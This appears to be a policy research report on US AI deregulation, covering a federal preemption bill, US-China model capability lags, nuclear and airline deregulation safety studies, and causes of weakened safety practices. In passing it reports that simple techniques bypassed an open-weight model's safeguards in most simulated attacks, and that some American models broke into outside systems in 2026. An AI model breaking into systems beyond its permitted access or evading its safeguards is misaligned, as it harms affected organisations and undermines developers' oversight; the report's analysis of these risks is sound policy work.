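|---|---|---|
| Size of company with the main duties | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly, with continuous assessment of the very largest developers |
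| Power to halt a model | None | Commerce Department can suspend it for 45 days provisionally, or 90 days after a full finding |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a suspension |

A developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million under the federal bill, but only $1 million in California if a court treated the lapse as one violation. State attorneys general could enforce much of the federal bill. The bill would also make these suspension orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law, officials could not have improvised measures on those grounds, such as the export controls on Fable 5.

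The federal bill is weaker than California's law in some ways. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $500 million on AI development over three years would count as large under California's law but not under the federal bill. The official in charge could raise the federal thresholds further by regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no route for reporting violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft protected whistleblowers, while under the new bill employees could report what they saw but might lose their jobs for it. California's own whistleblower protection might survive, since it does not clearly fall within any of the three areas the bill preempts.

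Enforcement matters more than any of these details. Suppose California has a 20% chance of fining a company $1 million for breaking its rules. The expected fine is $200,000. If the federal fine is $30 million but the chance of imposing it is only 1%, the expected fine is $300,000. At 0.5%, it falls to $150,000, and the federal law deters less despite its larger fine. These numbers are invented, but there are real reasons to doubt federal enforcement. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general would seek the fines, but the Commerce Department would write the rules, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, according to Bullock. If the rules are vague, violations will be hard to prove. The bill also gives the department 180 days to write its most important rules, so if preemption began at once, developers could spend six months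 without either the state rules or these federal ones.

A federal floor avoids most of this problem because it sets a minimum and lets states go further. The July bill instead set a ceiling in the three areas it covered. On 19 November 2026, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that adopts "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, and weaker ones would be overridden. In the invented example, a company that broke both sets of rules would face both expected fines, a total of $350,000 even with weak federal enforcement. Companies might still have to follow several sets of rules, which is what the industry wanted Congress to end.

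The revised text has not appeared, and the July bill will lapse with the current Congress in early January unless the House and Senate pass it first. Democrats are set to control both chambers after that (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). A moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them now looks very unlikely before 2029, since it would need Democratic votes in both chambers. A strong federal law is also uncertain, because Trump could veto it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democratic draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and a framework by the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat on "catastrophic" risks.

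Even under a federal floor, courts would have to decide which state rules were "more protective," and that has no obvious measure. A state might require reports within three days but only for incidents that injure someone, while federal law allowed fifteen days but also covered near misses. The state's rule would survive if the judge gave more weight to speed than to coverage.

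## Has the capability gap between the US and China changed, and what would that mean for risk?

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by roughly two to eight months, depending on the test and the date of comparison. China did much of its catching up in 2024, before the federal deregulation, and estimates since then conflict on whether the gap has widened or narrowed. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because people disagree about whether a larger American lead makes a catastrophe less likely.

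The gap matters because many supporters of deregulation wanted to protect the American lead. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), advocates of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

### From scores to months

Researchers can measure the gap in months by counting the time since an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind, or about three months. The leading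 American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by one day each day, although neither model had changed. An estimate made just before a Chinese release will therefore show a longer lag than one made just after. Comparing lags at release avoids this problem.

Like Raschka, most researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. That comparison now approximates the gap between the two countries fairly well because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. It was a poor approximation in mid-2024, when a leading open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, came from Meta, an American company. Raschka puts that model 71 days behind closed models. The comparison also leaves out any stronger Chinese model whose weights are private.

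If progress speeds up, the gap in ability also grows even when the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, judged by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If they doubled it every 2.75 months instead, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

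### What the testers found

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has a version of its capabilities index for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model on this index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Z.ai had released the weights in August, so the lag at release was closer to five months, still more than twice Kimi's 64 days on the general index.

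CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI scores models on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. By this formula, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

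In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on hacking. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. This agreement is useful because CAISI serves an administration that wants American dominance in AI, which might make readers wary of its verdicts on Chinese models. On longer simulated attacks, the British testers put GLM-5.2 nearly seven months behind.

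| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the best models, general index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
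| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models, general index | 3 months, or 2 at release |

### Two months or eight for the same model

DeepSeek's own published results imply that V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. Both figures can come from honest testing, because the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. These are four of CAISI's results:

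| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The first two tests are so easy for current models that a better model can barely outscore a weaker one. Public questions can also leak into a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. PortBench is private, so no developer could have trained on it. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas a company can pick which scores to publish. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that draws on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests deserve more weight. But the UK AISI says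 it did not tune the open-weight models for its tests and probably underestimated them slightly.

The true gap could also be wider or narrower than the public one, because companies in both countries may have unreleased models. Raschka dates each American score from the model's public release, but the company may have reached that level earlier. OpenAI, for example, had a very capable version of GPT-6 Astra about four weeks before it had the safeguards for a public release.

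A third source of disagreement is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected, but did not prove, that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear to match it on selected tests. If so, public test scores overstate the capabilities of distilled Chinese models. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

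Distillation also limits how far a leader can pull ahead. Each stronger American model that the public can use gives Chinese developers better outputs to train on, so faster American progress may also speed up Chinese progress.

### Before and after January 2025

The gap narrowed most clearly before deregulation could have had any effect. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which tracks Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The top American model's lead over the best Chinese one on that site fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. On a composite of tests by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, almost level with the 95.5 scored by GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

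The later figures conflict. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, while the UK AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking fell to four to seven months, from six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. But by Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026.

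Percentages are even harder to compare over time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year and 6% in June 2026. State-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% in October. Differences between tests are a much more likely explanation for the variation between these figures and Stanford's 1.7% than the American lead having grown at least fivefold during 2025 and then shrunk sharply.

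The data therefore rule out the claims that deregulation gave America a commanding lead and that China has caught up. The UK AISI's comparison is the best evidence that the gap has narrowed, because one institute did all the testing. But it covers only hacking and has no 2024 baseline.

### A deadline for defenders

When an American company finds that its model has a dangerous ability, it can limit who uses the model, watch for misuse and withdraw access. These controls no longer work once a model with the same ability is available for download, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The lag between the two models is therefore the time defenders have to prepare, if they can use the closed model in the meantime.

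For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who from April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The same paper, written for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a rival look dangerous, and GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index. But both models could build complete attacks on their own, so defenders had little more than four months before that ability became freely available.

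After someone finds a flaw, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. Publishing the fix can help attackers until users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied fixes for the Firefox browser that its maker had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 in computing each.

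If the lag is L and defenders need f months to find a flaw, r to repair it and u to get the repair to users, their margin is

L − (f + r + u).

If the lag is five months and defenders need two months to find a flaw, one to repair it and three to update everyone's software, they finish a month too late. Delivering updates a month sooner would help them as much as a lag one month longer.

The deadline also depends on what the downloadable model can do outside a laboratory. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's model on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The model completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this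 is stronger evidence of danger to small, badly protected organisations than to banks.

Developers of open-weight models can extend the deadline by delaying releases, but so far they have extended it very little. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Stopping Chinese releases altogether would extend the deadline by only a few months, because American companies publish weights too. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, so without Chinese models the lag on Raschka's index would grow from about three months to six.

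### Does a larger lead reduce risk?

Supporters of the AI Action Plan think a US lead over China reduces risk, because it gives the country time to prepare defences. A government that felt safely ahead could also delay a model's release. This argument applies best to hacking and biological weapons, since early warning is useful against both.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that giving up regulation to stay ahead makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows companies substantially, and getting ahead brings more security than hasty, lightly governed development takes away.

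Abiri argues against the first by pointing to the figures from 2024 and to the ways AI knowledge spreads, including cheaper computing, published models and researchers who change jobs. The argument is strong for any single ability, which rivals now tend to match within months. It is weaker for the lead as a whole, because Abiri relies partly on tests such as MMLU that hardly distinguish the best models any more, and because American companies were still several months ahead two years later. They appear to have a short lead that they renew with each release, which repeatedly gives defenders a little time but never puts the United States too far ahead to catch.

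Whether the second assumption holds depends on the rule. Suppose that the American lead is six months and China keeps its own pace. A rule that delays every American release by a month cuts the lead in released models to five months, where it stays. A rule that slows American research by 10% shrinks the lead by a tenth of a month every month and erases it in five years. The reporting duty that Trump revoked did neither, so removing it can't have added much to the lead. Supporters can answer that deregulation also removed the prospect of stricter rules, such as licensing, but that gain is as hard to measure as the loss of caution that critics fear.

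Abiri's objection to the third assumption is the most serious. A lead over China does not protect against an American model that its own developer can't control, and the models known to have broken into outside systems in the summer of 2026 were American. If the United States widens its lead by moving faster, it reaches the most dangerous abilities sooner and has less time to learn how to control them.

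A narrow gap is also dangerous because it tempts developers to cut corners, and Anthropic no longer promises to delay a model in a close race. But Anthropic's closest rivals are American. On Epoch's general index in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Extending the US lead over China by three months would therefore do little to reduce the pressure to cut corners.

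The gap can also stay the same while both countries become less careful, if each loosens its rules to keep up with the other and both speed up equally. Abiri calls this outcome "mutually assured deregulation" and sees a similar logic in Beijing, which dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its generative AI rules in 2023 but kept its security assessments and censorship.

### More chips for China, fewer rules at home

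Federal policy may have pushed the gap in both directions. Looser chip export controls could narrow it, because more advanced chips would let Chinese companies train larger models and run more experiments. Lighter rules at home could widen it if they let American companies develop AI faster.

Suppose that under the old policies an American model would have gained a dangerous ability in July 2027, and a Chinese open-weight model would have gained it in January 2028. Lighter rules bring the American date forward to May 2027, and extra chips bring the Chinese date forward to November 2027. The gap is still six months, but the ability arrives two months sooner in both countries. Tracking only the gap would therefore miss the risk that the two policies added.

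How strongly chips affect the gap is uncertain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China lags by only months despite this imbalance, which suggests that chips are not decisive. Abiri goes further, arguing that export controls have had limited effect. Abiri's evidence includes a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But patents at chip companies can't show how good China's AI models would have been with more chips. Copying a leader also takes less computing power than leading, so China might close a six-month gap with few chips and still need many more to get ahead.

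Dropping the Biden administration's chip rule in May 2025 is a weak test of the effect, because the older restrictions on China stayed in place. The change could have helped Chinese developers only indirectly, for example by making it easier to rent computing power in other countries. Quarterly figures for the chips that Chinese companies own or rent would show whether their supply grew after May 2025. Epoch's 10% figure can't show this, because it is a total since 2022.

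## How did researchers test whether deregulation made nuclear power and flying less safe?

The United States freed its airlines from price controls in 1978 and about half of its nuclear reactors around the turn of the century. Both times, critics predicted that competitive pressure would lead companies to neglect safety. Economists tested the predictions and found no good evidence that either industry had become more dangerous. They had much better records than anyone has for AI, but they studied a different kind of deregulation, in which safety regulators kept their powers.

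### Reactors sold and reactors kept

When the United States restructured its electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. The rest stayed under price regulation, and Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used them to estimate what would have happened at the sold reactors without the sale.

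The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. In an invented example, malfunctions fall from 1.2 to 0.6 a year at the average sold reactor and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the average unsold one. The estimated effect of the sales is the first drop minus the second, or 0.3 fewer malfunctions a year. A before-and-after comparison of the sold reactors alone would give 0.6, because it would include the improvement that unsold reactors also had. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

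Meltdowns are too rare to compare, so Hausman used four measures of less serious safety problems: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction (called initiating events), fires, the safety regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' exposure to radiation. On a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports that all four improved at the sold reactors. She calls the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are infrequent, but the improvement appeared in several versions of the analysis. The sold reactors were also generating considerably more electricity at the time, which could have created more opportunities for something to go wrong.

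Hausman's explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once it is built, so every hour of output was very profitable at market prices. An accident that shut the plant cost its owner far more than the repair, because the owner also lost that profit. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less to lose.

The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that it did not deteriorate. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found much smaller effects. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect on initiating events was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Their results do not suggest that the sales made reactors more dangerous, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small harm. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in the same journal.

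### Scoring near misses

A count of fires gives a small fire the same weight as one that disables the emergency pumps. A better measure is the probability that a near miss would have led to core damage, the severe overheating of a reactor's fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactor safety, estimates this probability for each near miss through its accident sequence precursor programme.

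The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a review committee in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island a year later persuaded the commission to adopt it. Plants must report certain events by law, and screeners discard about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant, which contains the chains of failures that could lead to core damage and a probability for each link. They change the model to match what broke and recalculate the risk.

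In a simplified example with invented numbers, a plant loses power from the grid 0.04 times a year on average. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 2% of the time, independently of the other. If both fail, there is a 5% chance that operators won't restore power before the core is damaged. One generator then sits broken for three months before anyone notices.

The chance of losing grid power in those three months is 0.04 × ¼, or 0.01. The risk of core damage is therefore:

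- with one generator broken: 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 × 10⁻⁵
- with both in working order: 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

The difference is 9.8 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 100,000. The NRC counts a fault like this as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the risk, so the broken generator qualifies even though the grid never failed. If the grid had failed while both generators were in working order, the probability of the first link would have been 100% instead of 1%, and the score would have been 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 50,000.

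Real scores vary widely. When a reactor at the South Texas plant lost grid power in July 2024, the score was four in a million. In 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry, checking for air leaks with a candle, started a fire that disabled all the emergency core cooling for one reactor. The NRC puts the chance that the fire would have led to core damage at 40%. The most recent event it scores at one in a thousand or more is the 2002 discovery of a degraded reactor vessel head and other faults at the Davis-Besse plant.

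The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65% of the combined risk. Nine of the ten precursors in 2024 came from the 165 reports that plants filed. Inspectors found the tenth, for which the plant had filed no report.

The NRC found no upward trend over the decade and takes this as a sign that its oversight works. But the plants' own efforts could produce the same result, and the total depends so heavily on two events that only a large change would stand out. The scores also depend on what the models include. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all the models in 2017 and high winds in 2020, which could raise some scores without any plant becoming more dangerous. Most models still leave out fires inside the plant, which analysts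 have to assess separately, even though the highest score on the NRC's list came from a fire.

### Air accidents before and after 1978

Until the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly a route and what they could charge. The Act gradually gave the airlines control of both. Rose (1991) reports in *Fear of Flying?* that accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from one in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to one in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

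This does not mean deregulation made flying safer, because accident rates had already been falling for decades. Rose extended the 1955–77 trend into the following years and found that actual rates stayed close to it, except in 1987–90, when they were slightly higher. Four years were too few to distinguish bad luck from greater danger, and it isn't obvious why deregulation would take almost ten years to do harm.

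An industry average can also hide differences between companies. Oster (2012), in *Airline Safety After Deregulation*, gives these rates of fatal accidents per million departures:

| Airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Established airlines | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Former charter and single-state airlines | 5.89 | 0.50 |
| New airlines | None | 1.49 |

The new airlines had almost seven times the fatal accident rate of the established ones, which fits the critics' fear that deregulation would let in less careful companies. But only three airlines had all the fatal accidents after 1978 in the last two rows, so one crash more or fewer would have changed those rates a lot. Oster concludes that the effect of newcomers was hard to assess but not large.

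The causes of accidents are a more direct test of whether airlines cut corners. If they had neglected maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents. Rose cites research by Oster and Zorn which found that this share fell. Among established airlines, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54% for all accidents. Another study found that airlines serviced jet engines in workshops less often, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down.

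Airline deregulation also affected road safety. Lower fares persuaded some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is much more dangerous. One estimate is that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose considers this implausibly large, but notes that even a fifth of that number would exceed the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years. A study that counted only plane crashes would have missed this effect, which may have been deregulation's largest effect on safety.

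### Profits and later accidents

Deregulation reached every airline at once, so researchers had no comparison group like the unsold reactors. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, instead tested part of the critics' argument. If competition makes flying dangerous by reducing profits, less profitable airlines should have more accidents.

Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and counted accidents that involved death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. In the model, an airline's expected number of accidents in a year is

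D × e^(βm + …),

where D is its number of flights and m is its operating margin the year before, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs. The omitted terms adjust for the year, the average length of flights, the airline's experience, and foreign and Alaskan operations. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident is expensive and lowers profits in the year it happens.

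Rose estimated β at −0.969, so an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher would have about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The standard error of this main estimate was 0.537, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2.02 to 0.08, narrowly including zero. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years, the link became stronger and more precise. That is evidence against the idea that the link exists only because some managers are good at both making money and keeping planes safe.

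The link seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may watch them more closely.

Rose also looked at incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but at the largest airlines higher margins were associated with more. Incidents are more common than accidents but much easier to hide, and a careful airline may report more of them, so the data may reflect reporting as much as danger. International flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic ones, and Rose suspects that underreporting is at least part of the reason.

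According to Brigham Young University, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Rose's results imply that a regulator should worry most about a small airline that is losing money, but Madsen's imply that it should worry about one close to its profit target, where managers may cut safety spending without quite meaning to.

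Rose's finding alone can't show whether deregulation made flying less safe, because that also depends on how much deregulation reduced airlines' profits. If it cut profit margins by five percentage points, the estimate implies about 5% more accidents than there would otherwise have been. An increase that small would be very hard to detect in annual accident rates, which vary considerably and were falling anyway. The before-and-after figures can therefore rule out a large decline in airline safety, but not a modest one.

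### What made the tests possible

Both industries had many similar units to compare. Reactors differ, but they are alike enough that those that weren't sold could show roughly what would have happened to the others without a sale. If there had been only three reactors and one had been sold, nobody could have separated the effect of the sale from that reactor's own history.

The sales also happened at different times, with 2001 as the median year. If one reactor changed owners in 1999 and another in 2003, an industry-wide shock in 2001 would come after the first sale but before the second, so researchers would be less likely to mistake it for an effect of ownership. Airline deregulation wasn't staggered in this way, so Rose had to rely on differences in profits and on 23 years of accident rates from before the Act.

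Those earlier records existed because the government had long required companies to report. Owners of sold and unsold reactors also had to report to the same regulator, so an owner could not improve its figures by disclosing less. Researchers studying AI have few of these advantages. Hausman had all of them, and two years of data were still enough to change whether the study's main effect was statistically significant.

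### Prices were free, but safety rules remained

The nuclear and airline reforms deregulated prices, routes and ownership, but the NRC could still shut down an unsafe reactor, and the FAA still set safety standards for airlines. The 2025 deregulation of AI targeted safety oversight itself, so these studies cannot show that it was harmless.

Hausman likewise notes that limits on liability mean a reactor's owner would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, so profit alone gives the owner too little reason to be careful. Her explanation for the improvement in safety depends on a strong regulator that can close a plant, so that a careless owner stands to lose money. She warns that the result might not hold under looser safety rules, or at a plant about to close, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

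Small commuter airlines offer some evidence about safety rules themselves. The FAA tightened their requirements for maintenance, training and pilots' qualifications in 1978, after years of work unrelated to deregulation. Oster gives the number of passenger deaths per million boardings:

| Commuter airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 |

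The 20 largest airlines were already doing what the new rules required, and their death rate hardly changed. The rate fell by more than 60% in both other groups. We would expect this pattern if the rules worked, although the smaller airlines also had more room to improve. Deregulation happened in the same year, so anyone who looked only at the date might have credited it with the improvement.

Evidence from nuclear licensing suggests the same. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) found that a 1% longer review of a reactor's operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reported incidents. Review length is a crude measure of thoroughness, but this finding is more relevant to the question about AI than a study of electricity prices is.

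A more direct test may now be under way. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, warn that developments over the previous year have challenged the NRC's independence. If oversight weakens, researchers will be able to compare new precursor scores with scores going back to the 1970s. But the NRC produces those scores, so if it became less willing or able to investigate near misses, the recorded risk could fall while the real risk rose.

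## Can any of these changes be traced to the 2025 policies?

Only one weakening of a safety practice has a documented link to the US government's turn against regulation. When Anthropic (2026) attached conditions to its promise to pause, it cited "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons. The other changes since January 2025 have plausible causes other than deregulation, and there are too few frontier developers to separate those causes from deregulation statistically.

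A policy's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the policy (the counterfactual). Suppose the share of a developer's compute used for safety fell from 8% to 6% after January 2025, but would have fallen to 6.5% anyway because training costs were rising. Deregulation then caused only half a percentage point of the two-point fall. Nobody can observe the 6.5%, so researchers have to estimate it from an earlier trend or from a company that the policy did not affect.

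The estimate also depends on which alternative the critics mean. In the narrowest, Trump leaves Biden's order in place and companies keep answering the Commerce Department's survey. In a broader one, officials also finish the draft reporting rule and then propose stricter ones. Sinha (2025), in *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, criticises deregulation but acknowledges that the United States had no significant AI regulation before Trump's second term apart from Biden's order. The narrow alternative therefore looks much like what happened, and most of the critics' case depends on the broader one, which is far harder to estimate.

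### Other causes at work

The most important confounder is that models began to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses pretraining loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before it is trained to solve problems and assist users. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

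Faster AI progress can lengthen the safeguard lag, leave outside testers without enough hard tasks and make break-ins more likely, even if no company becomes careless.

Deregulation is an unlikely cause of this break, which came about thirteen months after Trump revoked an order that had never limited training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes instead that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that the model it finished around March 2026 incorporated two years of research at once. OpenAI's data are consistent with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of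 measurement.

Other measures of progress sped up at other times:

| Measure | When it sped up | By how much | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that models can complete | From 2024 | Doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 | *METR Time Horizons* |
| OpenAI's best models on Epoch AI's general index | Mid to late 2024 | About 2 times | nostalgebraist |
| Anthropic's best models on the same index | Late 2025 | About 2 times | nostalgebraist |
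| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times | Cotra and Denain |

The change in task length described in the forum post *METR Time Horizons* began while Biden was president. The two middle rows come from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), where nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from training models to reason, but that Anthropic got it later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and also credits reasoning models. A federal policy that reached both companies on the same day would probably have sped them up at about the same time, but they sped up at different times.

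Researchers who want to adjust for faster progress have to choose one of these measures, and their choice could change what they conclude about deregulation. Pretraining loss indicates that 2025 was a slow year at OpenAI, while task length places it in a fast period that began in 2024. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes part of the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing longer answers.

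Commercial competition also intensified. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to launch new tools for businesses, according to *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN story published by CP24. By October, Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike expensive delays regardless of who is president.

But deregulation may have made existing competition between companies more dangerous by persuading them that no rule binding all of them was coming. If so, a study that adjusted for competition would remove part of deregulation's effect.

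Some of the changes that critics attribute to deregulation started in 2024. That year, OpenAI closed two safety teams and China did much of its catching up with the US in AI. Anthropic was also rewriting its safety policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates version 2.0 to 15 October 2024, three weeks before Trump won the election.

While the federal government deregulated AI, new laws in Europe and California pushed companies to be more careful. European duties on the most powerful general-purpose models applied for about nine of the sixteen months of deregulation, and California's SB 53 applied for the last four. If these laws fully offset the effect of deregulation, developers' conduct would look unchanged, and an observer would wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

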